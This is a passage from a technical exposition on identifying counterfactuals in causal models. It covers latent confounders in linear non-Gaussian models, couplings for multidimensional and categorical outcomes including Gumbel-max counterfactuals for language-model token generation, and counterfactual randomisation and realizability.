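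If everyone's response were a straight line and experimenters could set every real-valued dose, the results would determine the joint distribution of U and β, by the Cramér–Wold theorem. We could then compute the distribution of a person's counterfactual outcome, but usually not its exact value, because we can't recover both her U and her β from one observed outcome. Such experiments can't rule out noise reversal, because a patient's response in that rival model isn't a straight line.

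Data can sometimes rule out constant coefficients. Pearl shows that in a linear model the average effect on people who took the treatment equals the average effect on the whole population. In survey A, treatment raised the recovery rate by 0.7 among people who took it but would have lowered it by 0.1 among those who did not, so no constant coefficient fits both groups.

### When variables share unobserved causes

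We could handle shared unobserved causes when we had experiments, because we could compute the residuals and see how they depended on one another. Without experiments, we have to find the coefficients some other way before we can compute the residuals.

Schkoda and colleagues explain the problem with two observed variables and one unobserved cause, L. With numbers, their example becomes

X = L + ε_X

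Y = 2X + 3L + ε_Y,

where L, ε_X and ε_Y are independent and non-Gaussian. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 5L + 2ε_X + ε_Y. An extension of ICA for mixtures with more sources than observed variables can recover this pattern. One source adds 5 to Y for each unit it adds to X, another adds 2, and a third affects only Y. No source affects X alone, so X must come before Y.

But we don't know which source is the noise of X. If it is the one that adds 2, the effect of X on Y is 2. If it is the one that adds 5, the effect is 5, and the unobserved cause has a direct effect of −3. The two models have the same observational distribution, but for a unit with x = 1 and y = 9, the outcome at x = 0 would have been 7 in the true model and 4 in the other. If X and Y share k unobserved causes, the effect of X on Y has k + 1 possible values.

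The answer also depends on which variables are Gaussian. *Linear SCM Identification in the Presence of Confounders and Gaussian Noise* (Sanjaroon and Ramazi, 2025) studies models in which only the unobserved causes are non-Gaussian. If ε_X and ε_Y in the example are standard normal, we can now distinguish L from the noise of X because only L is non-Gaussian. But we can't determine the causal order from the remaining Gaussian parts of X and Y. The data also fit a model in which Y comes first and X = 0.4Y − L + noise, so that X has no effect on Y.

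| Noise | Unobserved cause | Possible effects of X on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Gaussian | Non-Gaussian | 2 or 5 |
| Gaussian | Non-Gaussian | 2 or 0 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | infinitely many |

An experiment on X would show an effect of 2 in every row. For n observed variables with Gaussian noise, Sanjaroon and Ramazi proved that at most n! models fit the data, and only one does if we know the causal order. Their result requires that the unobserved causes are no more numerous than the observed variables, have no Gaussian component, and have linearly independent patterns of effects.

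### Finding the direction in practice

*Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that non-Gaussian data can identify the causal direction between two variables however many unobserved causes they share. The method uses cumulants, which are numerical summaries of a distribution. First- and second-order cumulants describe means, variances and covariances, and all higher-order cumulants are zero for Gaussian variables.

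The idea is easiest to see without a shared cause. Let Y = γX + U_Y, where X and U_Y are independent and have mean 0. The third-order cumulants E(X³), E(X²Y) and E(XY²) are then in the ratio 1 : γ : γ², so

E(X³) E(XY²) = [E(X²Y)]².

If X and U_Y are both skewed and γ isn't 0, the equation fails when we swap X and Y. A researcher can therefore find the cause by checking the equation in both directions.

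Each shared cause adds terms to these cumulants, so the test needs higher orders. With m shared causes, Chen and colleagues' method uses cumulants of order 2m + 3, or fifth-order for one shared cause and ninth-order for three. These involve averages of products of five or nine measurements, and a few extreme observations can dominate those averages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates have a large variance. Schkoda and colleagues' method needs only third- and fourth-order cumulants for one shared cause and also returns the list of possible effects.

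### Using the diagram and partial experiments

Other observed variables can remove the ambiguity. *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (Tramontano, Kivva and colleagues, 2024) shows when this happens in linear non-Gaussian models. If we don't know the diagram, the total effect of X on Y is ambiguous exactly when some unobserved cause affects X and X's descendants but no other observed variables, and also reaches Y by a route that avoids X. Suppose L in our example also affects a blood test, but X doesn't. The blood test then depends on L but not on the noise of X, so we can tell the two apart, and observational data give the effect of X as 2.

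An instrument, such as a random offer I of the drug, helps only if we know something about the diagram. Let X = I + L + ε_X and leave the equation for Y unchanged. We can still exchange the roles of L and ε_X, but the equation for Y becomes

Y = 5X − 3I − 3L′ + ε_Y,

where L′ is the old ε_X. The alternative therefore needs a direct arrow from the offer to the outcome. If we know that the offer works only through the drug, we can reject this model, and the effect is 2. With that knowledge we don't need non-Gaussian noise, because Cov(I, Y)/Cov(I, X) also gives 2.

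Cai and Hara (2026), in *Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants*, propose choosing the diagram with the fewest arrows when we lack such knowledge. In the alternative above, the coefficient −3 of the offer must exactly match the coefficient −3 of L′. Almost any other combination of coefficients would produce data that the simpler diagram can't fit. This is a good reason to prefer the simpler diagram, assuming the true coefficients don't happen to match. Counting arrows doesn't help in the original example with only X and Y, because the models with effects 2 and 5 have the same diagram.

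All these results assume that unobserved causes act linearly. *Parameter Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models under General Confounding* (Tramontano, Drton and Etesami, 2024) allows them to act in any way, but keeps the effects between observed variables linear. If X and Y share an unobserved cause and nothing else is available, infinitely many values for the effect of X on Y then fit the data, rather than the two that fit when the unobserved cause acts linearly.

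For a known diagram, their criterion shows when we can still find the coefficients in the equation for Y. An ancestor of Y is useful if it shares no unobserved cause with Y, or if it shares one with some other variable that shares none with Y. We must connect each parent of Y to a different useful ancestor by directed paths that have no variables in common. A parent that is itself useful needs no path. In the instrument example, the offer is a useful ancestor, and the path I → X connects it to X, the only parent of Y.

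The criterion fails if one offer affects two drugs, X₁ and X₂, that each share unobserved causes with Y. Suppose the offer raises X₁ by 1, X₂ by 2 and Y by 8. If a and b are the drugs' effects on Y, we know only that a + 2b = 8. An experiment on X₁ that finds a = 2 would also determine b = 3. Tramontano and colleagues extend their criterion to cases like this, where researchers already know some coefficients. If the unobserved causes act linearly, observational data alone may be enough. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) uses higher-order cumulants to study models with fewer instruments than treatments.

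Data from several populations can also replace some experiments. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) assumes that the coefficients between observed variables are the same in every population, and doesn't necessarily require non-Gaussian noise.

The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that in more complicated diagrams, researchers may recover the directions of some arrows but not others. *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (Dai, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly which linear non-Gaussian diagrams can produce the same observational distributions, even with feedback loops and any arrangement of unobserved variables. To choose among these diagrams, researchers need further information, such as experiments or a preference for fewer arrows.

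### Almost all linear models and almost all models

Most of these results from observational data hold for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. For example, an instrument identifies the effect of treatment unless its own effect on treatment is exactly zero. Values near these exceptions can still matter in practice. If an offer barely changes the dose, the ratio of covariances has a denominator close to zero, and a small sampling error can change the estimate greatly. Our proof for combined experimental and observational data has no exceptions.

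The hierarchy theorems, by contrast, showed that experiments almost never determine all counterfactuals. The results are compatible because the hierarchy theorems allow any mechanism, whereas in a linear model only the coefficients and the noise distribution can vary. The hierarchy theorems concern discrete variables, but noise reversal gives an even stronger conclusion for continuous ones. For every linear model with at least two variables and independent continuous noise, there is a nonlinear model that matches it on all experiments but differs on some counterfactual. This is true even if no variable affects any other, because the nonlinear model can reverse the noise of one variable depending on the value of another. A proof that covers almost all linear models therefore gives no reason to think that the true model is linear.

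## Outcomes with several dimensions or unordered categories

When an outcome is a single number, we can assume that patients keep their ranks when the treatment changes, and this determines their counterfactual outcomes. Many outcomes can't be ranked. If one patient has lower blood pressure than another but more pain, neither has the higher outcome. Diagnoses have no natural order, and neither do the possible next words of a text. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for rank preservation, but different substitutes can fit the same experiments perfectly and still imply different counterfactual outcomes for the same patient.

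### Rotating the noise

Suppose we take two measurements of each patient, and the noise is a pair of independent standard normal variables, u = (u₁, u₂). In one model, the measurements equal u with or without treatment. In another, they equal u without treatment and (−u₂, u₁), which is u rotated by 90 degrees, with treatment.

Rotating a standard normal distribution about the origin doesn't change it, so the two models predict the same distribution of outcomes in every experiment. But for an untreated patient with measurements (1, 0), the outcome with treatment would have been (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second. Models that rotate by other angles give the other points on the unit circle.

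Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman turned this idea into a general impossibility result. They take any mechanism with noise in two or more dimensions, relabel the noise so that it is standard normal, and rotate it at some treatment values but not others. The new mechanism fits the data exactly as well as the old one, even with unlimited data, a known diagram and no unobserved common causes. But the two mechanisms give different answers about what would have happened if treatment had moved from one set of values to the other. The only exception is a mechanism whose output does not change when its noise is rotated, and such a mechanism needs only one dimension of noise.

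Rotations are a small part of the problem. In *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) consider mechanisms that are smooth and one-to-one in the noise. For a single continuous outcome, this requirement leaves two possible answers, one that preserves ranks and one that reverses them. For two or more outcomes with a smooth, positive density, they prove that any point could have been a patient's outcome under the other treatment, whatever we observed for her.

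### How wrong a well-fitting network can be

Researchers often learn mechanisms for images and other high-dimensional outcomes by training neural networks to reproduce the observed data. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods. The guarantees it lists for all counterfactuals require mechanisms that are one-to-one in the noise, as well as further conditions. For other networks, it describes a check by Xia and co-authors, who train two networks to match the data, one while maximizing the query and the other while minimizing it. Xia and co-authors treat the query as identified if both networks give the same answer.

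The worst-case error that Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman recommend reporting comes from a similar search:

1. Train a network to fit the data.
2. Train a second network to fit the data equally well, but with counterfactual predictions that differ from the first network's by a chosen amount.
3. Increase that amount until the second network no longer fits.

They measure disagreement relative to the average squared change in the outcome when the treatment changes. In a test with a single outcome that always increased with the noise, requiring any disagreement worsened the fit. When the noise and outcomes were two-dimensional, the fit stayed good until the disagreement reached about 1, so two networks that fit equally well could differ by as much as the outcome typically changes. The search can miss networks that disagree more, so the true worst case may be higher.

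### Ranking one measurement at a time

*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, by Chen and Du, starts by asking which differences between models are harmless. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if, for each variable, we can relabel the noise in one model as the noise in the other so that:

- the relabelling is one-to-one and turns one noise distribution into the other;
- matching noise values produce the same outcome at every setting of the variable's parents.

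Chen and Du prove that two such models agree on every counterfactual if they have no feedback loops. This extends the earlier result about relabelling the noise of one-to-one mechanisms. It does not apply to our two rotation models because they would need different relabellings with and without treatment.

One way to guarantee an isomorphism is to assume that mechanisms are triangular and monotone. We put the measurements in a fixed order and give each its own noise coordinate. The first measurement depends only on the first noise coordinate, the second on the first two, and so on. Each measurement is also strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in its own coordinate, and the direction is the same at every parent setting. Observational data then determine every counterfactual if the model is also Markovian, the causal order is known, and the observed variables have a positive density.

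This assumes a coupling called the Knothe–Rosenblatt transport. A patient keeps her rank on the first measurement, then her rank on the second among people who share her value of the first, and so on for the remaining measurements. A 90-degree rotation breaks the rule because it makes the first measurement depend on the second noise coordinate.

Chen and Du tested the theory on 50 artificial datasets with three to eight variables each. They trained networks that met all the conditions and then dropped one condition at a time. The table gives the average error of the counterfactual predictions for two kinds of network.

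| Condition dropped | Composed transformations | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Triangular form | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Independent noise | 1.69 | 0.53 |
| Correct causal order | 2.64 | 0.79 |

The two largest errors are very uncertain, with 95% margins of 2.6 and 3.7. All the true mechanisms were triangular and monotone, so the experiment shows that the condition helps when it holds. We can't learn from it whether blood pressure and pain follow such a rule, or which should come first.

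### Moving points as little as possible

Some outcomes, such as the pixels of an image, have no sensible order. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) proposes a rule that doesn't need one. For a given treatment, many maps turn the noise distribution into the outcome distribution. The paper assumes that the true mechanism is the map that moves points the least, measured by average squared distance. Under fairly general conditions, a theorem by Brenier guarantees that exactly one such map exists and that it is the gradient of a convex function. For a one-dimensional outcome, this gradient is an increasing function, so the rule reduces to rank preservation.

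The rule excludes the rotation model. Leaving every point where it is produces the same distribution as rotating all of them, with no movement.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues present their condition as a form of monotonicity for vectors, in which the outcome never moves against a change in the noise:

⟨f(u) − f(v), u − v⟩ ≥ 0 for any two noise values u and v.

Identification comes from requiring the map to move points as little as possible, which is a stronger condition than this inequality. The inequality alone would not identify anything, because a rotation by 45 degrees also satisfies it.

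They also state that the map from actual to counterfactual outcomes satisfies the same inequality, but this isn't always true. Let the noise be uniform on the unit square. Suppose an untreated patient with outcome (y₁, y₂) has noise (y₁ + 0.8y₂, 0.8y₁ + y₂), and that treatment turns noise (u₁, u₂) into the outcome (9u₁, u₂). Both mechanisms move points as little as possible. If one untreated patient's outcome differs from another's by (0.25, −1), their noise differs by (−0.55, −0.8) and their treated outcomes by (−4.95, −0.8). The inner product of the two outcome differences is about −0.44, so the counterfactuals don't preserve order in the stated sense, although they are still unique.

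Uniqueness also depends on fixing the noise distribution. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues assume it is uniform on a cube. Braun and colleagues show that a different choice can change the counterfactuals under optimal transport, though not under the triangular rule.

For example, suppose the two measurements are independent and standard normal without treatment. With treatment, each is still standard normal, but their correlation is 0.6. For an untreated patient with measurements (1, 0), the rules give the following outcomes with treatment.

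| Rule | Outcome with treatment |
|---|---|
| Triangular, first measurement first | (1, 0.6) |
| Triangular, second measurement first | (0.8, 0) |
| Optimal transport, standard normal noise | (0.95, 0.32) |
| Optimal transport, normal noise with variances 4 and 1 | (0.98, 0.42) |

In the first row, the patient keeps her value of 1 on the first measurement. Her second measurement was average, and the mean second measurement among treated people with a first measurement of 1 is 0.6. All four rules reproduce the trial results exactly.

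De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on ellipses, for which they knew the true counterfactuals. The noise consists of the lengths of an ellipse's two half-axes, the parent is an angle, and the outcome is a point on the ellipse. Given one point and its angle, a network must predict the rest of the ellipse. When the angles were assigned at random, an earlier network by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an average error of 607%, while the optimal-transport network had an error of 0.76%.

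However, a similar network without optimal transport had an error of only 2.3%, so most of the improvement must come from something else. Optimal transport mattered more when the networks had to compute each answer in two steps, where it reduced the error from 33.6% to 1.06%. During training, noise should be matched with outcomes separately at each angle, because matching them in mixed batches makes the noise depend on the angle, and the method assumes that noise and angle are independent.

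De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also changed the recorded race of patients in chest X-rays and used a classifier to check whether the new images matched. The classifier's score differed from its score on real images by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for an earlier method. They caution that such checks don't establish that the counterfactuals are identified.

### Adding the same disturbance

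In some physical systems, there is a reason to prefer the simpler additive-noise rule. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers a boat that an unseen current pushes off course. To estimate where the boat would have ended up on another heading, we take its actual position and add the average position for that heading minus the average for the actual one. The rule works in any number of dimensions and doesn't require an order or a choice of noise distribution.

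The rule is exact if the effect of changing the heading doesn't depend on the current. If the engine and the current act as separate forces, this is approximately true over a short time, because each can alter the other's effect only through the movement it has already caused. The squared error, as a share of the variance due to the disturbance, shrinks at least as fast as the square of the time step.

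In four simulated systems, networks that predict only average outcomes explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes. Adding the observed disturbance raised this to 86–96%. The rule can fail when objects collide or when the disturbance multiplies the action, as with a worn motor.

As with a single outcome, trial data can refute the additive rule but can't confirm it. The rule fails in the example with correlated measurements, because adding a constant can't change a correlation. In the rotation example, the rule fits the data perfectly and gives (1, 0), even if the true value is (0, 1).

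### Checking a rule with covariates

Patients' characteristics can rule out some of the alternatives. Suppose the old patients in the rotation example are those with positive u₁, the young are those with negative u₁, and age has no other connection to the measurements. Treated old patients have positive first measurements in the first model and positive second measurements in the rotation model, so a trial that records age can distinguish the two. Such a trial still can't rule out that treatment reverses the sign of u₂ in both groups, so an untreated patient with (1, 1) might have had either (1, 1) or (1, −1) if treated.

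Braun and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly the transformations that leave the outcome distribution unchanged at every covariate value. When the outcome consists of two measurements, three groups of patients can be enough to remove the ambiguity if their noise distributions differ sufficiently at every noise value.

This also gives a way to test a proposed mechanism. We use the mechanism to calculate each patient's noise, then check whether treated and untreated patients with the same covariates have the same noise distribution. Braun and colleagues applied the test to ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs, using two kinds of immune cell count as the outcomes. The test clearly rejected a mechanism that reflected the noise, but it couldn't distinguish the triangular rule from optimal transport. It assumes that the covariates have no direct effect on the outcome. If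 age directly affected cell counts, the test could reject a correct mechanism.

### Categories without an order

One way to construct a mechanism for a categorical outcome is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the categories' probabilities. Each unit has a random number U, and its category is the one whose segment contains U. Treatment changes the segments but not U. This rule requires us to put the categories in some order.

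Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the order assigned to the categories can change the counterfactual outcome. Four categories have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different action changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Under that action, every unit in category 2 would have moved to category 3 if the categories are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but to category 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. Experiments cannot determine which order is right.

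The move to category 3 is odd, because the new action makes category 3 less likely and leaves category 2 as likely as before. To exclude such cases, Oberst and Sontag propose **counterfactual stability**. Under this condition, a unit can move from category i to category j only if the probability of j rises by a larger factor than the probability of i. (If both probabilities fall, j's must fall by less.)

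They then give a mechanism that satisfies the condition, the Gumbel-max model:

1. For each category k, draw independent noise G_k from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.
2. Add the logarithm of the category's probability, log p_k.
3. Choose the category with the highest total.

Each category then wins with exactly its own probability. To compute a counterfactual, we keep the noise and change the probabilities. The model is stable because if category i beat category j, and log p_i rises by at least as much as log p_j, then i still beats j.

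Suppose three categories have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) without treatment and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with it. Under the Gumbel-max model, the probability that category i wins in both cases is

1 / [sum over k of max(p_k/p_i, p'_k/p'_i)],

where p and p' are the probabilities without and with treatment. For category 2 this is 1/(2 + 1 + 0.667) = 0.273. Dividing by 0.3 gives the probability that an untreated unit in category 2 would have stayed there with treatment.

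| Mechanism | Probability of staying in category 2 |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.909 |
| Threshold rule, order 1, 2, 3 | 0.667 |
| Threshold rule, order 1, 3, 2 | 1 |
| Independent outcomes | 0.3 |

Independence is not stable, because under it a tenth of the units in category 2 would move to category 3 even though the probability of category 3 has halved. The other three mechanisms are stable. Without stability, the value could be anything from 0 to 1. Stability alone narrows the range to 0.667 to 1, and the figure of 0.909 comes from the additional assumption of Gumbel noise.

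With only two categories, stability reduces to monotonicity. In our original trial, it implies that treatment harms no one, which survey A refuted. Stability is a substantive claim about individuals, even though it may sound like common sense.

Oberst and Sontag used simulated patients with sepsis to test a method for checking treatment policies learned by a computer. For each recorded patient, the method infers noise that fits what happened and replays the case under the new policy. Doctors can then review the cases in which the policy would supposedly have made the largest difference. Every model that matches the transition probabilities gives the same average result for the policy, but the models differ in which patients it would have saved. The choice of coupling therefore determines which cases the doctors review.

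### Bounds instead of a single model

In a Markov decision process, each new state depends on the current state and the chosen action. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), by Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, computes bounds over all compatible models instead of relying on Gumbel noise. A follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), explains that bounds without further assumptions tend to be loose or to run from 0 to 1, and that the problem compounds over several steps.

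Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and a second condition, which they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, an outcome that was observed is at least as likely in the counterfactual case as it ordinarily would be under the new action, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't is no more likely than it ordinarily would be under that action.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, repeats an example of theirs in which the Gumbel-max model violates the second condition. The probabilities of three categories change from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.4, 0, 0.6), and we have observed a unit in category 2. Category 2 is now impossible, so the unit must move. Under the Gumbel-max model, it moves to category 3 with probability 0.65, which exceeds that category's new probability of 0.6. Stability alone allows any value from 0 to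 0.75. Adding counterfactual monotonicity gives exactly 0.6, because the unit cannot move to either remaining category with a probability higher than that category's new probability.

### Counterfactual text from language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure draws one at random. One can therefore ask what the model would have generated in reply to a different prompt if the random draws had been the same.

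*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), by Chatzi and co-authors, uses the Gumbel-max model to sample tokens. The program generates text with Gumbel noise, then generates it again with the same noise after a change to the input. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the program draws A. If the change raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3, stability guarantees that the program will draw A again.

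*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), by Ravfogel and co-authors, applies the same idea to changes inside the model, such as removing one of its components. Given an existing text, their algorithm samples noise values that would have produced it under the original model, then runs the altered model with the same noise to generate the counterfactual text.

In a program that generates text, the coupling can be a fact about how the program samples tokens. If the program draws tokens with Gumbel noise and stores the noise, rerunning it with that noise gives the correct counterfactual for that program. Other programs use the threshold rule, with one random number and a numbered list of tokens. Their counterfactuals can depend on how the tokens are numbered, even though the numbering doesn't change the probabilities of the texts they produce.

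Gumbel noise also biases the new text toward the old one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that these token-level counterfactuals always increase the probability of the token the model actually produced. In our three-category example, the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.909. The increase can be small when the new prompt makes the token unlikely. If the new prompt lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 and there is only one alternative, the counterfactual probability is 0.02 instead of 0.01.

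### Treating the model as random

Beckers argues that language models don't need noise variables, and represents them by a causal Bayesian network in which each token depends on all the text before it. A separate rule defines counterfactuals: a variable keeps its actual value if its parents have their actual values, and otherwise we draw it afresh from its usual probabilities given its parents' new values.

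Each token's parents include the entire prompt, so if we change the prompt, we have to draw every token afresh, and we learn nothing about the new answer from the original one. To find out what the model might have written in reply to another prompt, we give it that prompt. In our three-category example, this gives 0.3, the same value as assuming independence. Anyone who can query a language model can use this method, even on commercial models whose sampling procedure is secret.

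Beckers's rule is consistent with the result that experiments leave couplings open, because it supplies the missing information by definition. Whether a system's randomness is real or only reflects our ignorance is a wider dispute. For language models, Beckers's practical argument is that the details of the random draws are irrelevant to most questions. For example, if a program uses the clock to generate its random numbers, taking those details into account could make its most likely answer to a different prompt depend on the day we ran it.

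Beckers also argues that similarity to the original text is useful for some purposes but not others. Benz and co-authors, for example, use shared noise to compare language models with fewer samples. But researchers who want to explain an answer may look for a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer, and stability makes such changes harder to find.

For those who want stability, Beckers proposes adding it directly by excluding every category that would violate it and rescaling the ordinary probabilities of the rest. If a variable has 1,000 equally likely values under both prompts, the observed value is then certain to stay the same, whereas the unrestricted rule makes all 1,000 values equally likely.

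Unlike the Gumbel-max model, the restricted version can fail to reproduce the outcome probabilities under the new condition. In our three-category example, a unit in category 2 may stay or move to category 1, so it stays with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33. Repeating the calculation for units in categories 1 and 3 and averaging over all units gives category 1 a counterfactual probability of 0.82. Its actual probability under the new condition is 0.6, which the unrestricted rule and the Gumbel-max model both give. The restricted rule is therefore not a coupling of the two distributions, and using it to estimate how often a new prompt produces a given answer would give the wrong rate.

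## Experiments that reach some counterfactual distributions directly

Rank preservation, linearity and Gumbel noise are assumptions that replace information an ordinary trial doesn't collect. A different experiment can sometimes collect part of that information. The simplest change is to ask participants, before randomising them, which treatment they would choose. Each record then contains a person's own choice, X, and her outcome under the assigned treatment, Y_x. The records are a sample from the joint distribution of Y_x and X, which is counterfactual because the choice and the assignment can differ.

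With a binary treatment, a trial that records people's choices only confirms what we found by subtraction, for example that the non-takers in survey A would recover at a rate of 0.3 if treated. We learn something new when there are three doses. Our earlier data determined only the average of the rates at which people who chose no treatment (a) and people who chose the low dose (b) would recover on the high dose. The trial measures the two rates separately and might give a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. This assumes that people's stated choices match what they would have done.

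Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, generalise this idea to **counterfactual randomisation**. The experimenter randomises the value of X that enters one or more of the mechanisms directly downstream. The unit keeps its natural value of X, which the other mechanisms still receive. An ordinary trial overwrites X for every mechanism.

### Recolouring the cars

Their main example is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. An auditor suspects that a car's colour (X) directly affects the decision to issue a ticket (Y). Colour may also affect speeding (Z), because pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car. In a later version, unlabelled obstacles in the road affect both speeding and the decision, so a two-headed arrow joins Z and Y.

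The auditor wants to estimate the natural direct effect of colour. This requires P(Y_{red,Z_blue} = 1), the ticket rate if the system received footage of a red car but each driver drove as she would in a blue one. Ordinary experiments can't identify this rate, for the same reason they failed when aspirin use and recovery shared a cause.

The auditor can measure it by taking footage of blue cars and editing the pixels so that the cars look red:

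1. The ticket rate in the edited footage is P(Y_{red,Z} = 1 | X = blue), where Z is how the drivers actually drove.
2. These drivers were in blue cars, so Z equals Z_blue, and the rate is P(Y_{red,Z_blue} = 1 | X = blue).
3. If colour shares no unobserved cause with speeding or tickets, drivers of blue cars are representative of all drivers. We can then drop the condition, which leaves P(Y_{red,Z_blue} = 1).

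If the system tickets 8% of drivers in the original footage and 11% in the edited footage, the direct effect of red rather than blue is 3 percentage points.

Step 3 fails if, say, people who like driving fast prefer red cars. The result then applies only to people who drive blue cars. To cover everyone, the auditor could first assign blue cars to a random sample of drivers and then edit the footage.

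The method also requires the edit to change everything from which the system can infer the colour, and nothing else. A blue reflection left on the road, for example, could bias the result. In effect, the auditor has split the treatment into two components, the car's paint and its colour on film, much as the drug manufacturer split a pill into two ingredients.

### Which distributions an experiment can sample

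Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions produces samples from it. They assume a unit can go through each mechanism at most once. For example, after a patient takes a drug, nobody can return her to her earlier state. Even if an antidote exists, she may have developed a tolerance, so they count a second treatment as an experiment on a new unit.

Suppose an experimenter could separately randomise the input to every mechanism. To find out whether she could sample a joint distribution, we first remove any settings that have no effect. We then list each variable in the distribution together with its causes in that variable's world, leaving out variables that an intervention sets. She can sample the distribution if and only if no variable appears in the list under two different settings.

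| Joint distribution | Diagram | Variables in the list | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_1 and X | X → Y | Y_1, X | yes |
| Y_1 and Y_0 | X → Y | Y_1, Y_0 | no |
| Y_0, X and Y | X → Y | Y_0, X, Y | no |
| Y_1 and Z_0 | X → Y, X → Z | Y_1, Z_0 | yes |
| Y_1 and Z_0 | X → A, A → Y, A → Z | Y_1, Z_0, A_1, A_0 | no |

The second row rules out sampling the distribution behind the PNS, and the third does the same for the PN. In the last row, A would have to respond to both treatment values in the same unit. A recanting witness causes the same problem.

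The fourth row is the kind of distribution in the recovery and headaches example, which ordinary experiments couldn't determine. Raghavan and Bareinboim give an example in which an experimenter can sample a distribution of this kind. A college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for scholarships. It can send both models the same CV with a different name on each copy, so that they infer different races. This works only if nothing but the name reveals the applicant's race.

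The college wants to know whether applicants of one race who pass the admission screen but fail the scholarship screen would also have failed the scholarship screen if they had been of the other race. When the college trained its classifiers to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary experiments, the counterfactual disparity still exceeded 5 percentage points in nearly half of 1,000 simulations. Classifiers trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always kept the disparity within 5 points.

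Few medical treatments can be applied this easily to one mechanism but not another. For example, nobody can give a drug to a patient's liver and withhold it from her brain. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, therefore require researchers to specify which mechanisms they can act on before working out which actions are worth trying.

### Two intermediate layers

Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, define two layers between ordinary experiments and the full set of counterfactual distributions:

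- In layer 2.25, the experimenter records the natural value of X and assigns one new value, which all the mechanisms downstream receive. This gives distributions such as P(Y_x, Z_x, X).
- In layer 2.5, different mechanisms can receive different values. This gives distributions such as P(Y_x, Z_x', X), and includes everything that is realizable in principle.

The layers also separate testable assumptions from untestable ones. Suppose X affects Y and Z, and nothing unobserved affects any two of the three. In a full structural causal model, the pair (Y_1, Y_0) is then independent of the pair (Z_1, Z_0). No experiment can test this, because that would require measuring both Y_1 and Y_0 in the same unit. But an experimenter who can deliver different values of X to the two mechanisms can test whether Y_1 is independent of Z_0. The cross-world independence in mediation analysis is testable in the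 same way, provided that an experimenter can in practice deliver different treatment values to the mediator and the outcome.

### Identification from counterfactual data

Counterfactual data can also help with queries that nobody has sampled directly. Raghavan and Bareinboim's CTFIDU+ (2026) extends CTFID to data from counterfactual randomisation.

In the traffic example, both CTFID and CTFIDU+ begin by rewriting the query as

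sum over z of P(Y_{red,z} = 1, Z_blue = z).

Y and Z share an unobserved cause, so each term is a single factor. CTFID fails because that factor contains two conflicting colours, blue for Z and red for Y. CTFIDU+ searches the available data for a larger distribution that contains the factor, and the edited footage provides one, P(X = blue, Z_blue = z, Y_{red,z} = 1). Colour is in its own c-component, so dividing by P(X = blue) gives the factor.

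We can't always extract a factor from a larger distribution. Suppose treatment X and recovery Y share an unobserved cause, and we want P(Y_1 = 1). A trial that records participants' own choices gives the joint distribution of X and Y_1, and summing over X gives P(Y_1 = 1). But in a survey, the outcome is Y_1 for takers and Y_0 for non-takers, so summing over X mixes the two. In general, CTFIDU+ can't sum out a variable whose value is also the setting for another variable that must be kept.

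Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that CTFIDU+ is complete. Whenever it fails, two models with the given diagram produce the same listed data but give different answers to the query, so no other method could find a formula. But like ID*, it misses answers that we can find by subtraction when the treatment is binary.

### The limit of identification

No experiment could sample the distribution of a query outside layer 2.5, even with separate control over every mechanism's input. The 2026 paper also shows that if we assume nothing about the functions, realizable data don't identify such a query in any diagram.

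The proof follows from how CTFIDU+ works. Once we add all the relevant causes, a query outside layer 2.5 contains some variable W under two different settings. Both versions of W depend on the same noise, so they belong to the same factor. But each unit goes through W's mechanism only once, so no realizable dataset contains both versions. CTFIDU+ must therefore fail on the query, and because it is complete, there must be two models that give the query different values.

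By contrast, every query in layer 2, 2.25 or 2.5 has some diagram under which we can compute it from data in a lower layer. With the hormone diagram, for example, we computed the effect of a drug from survey data alone.

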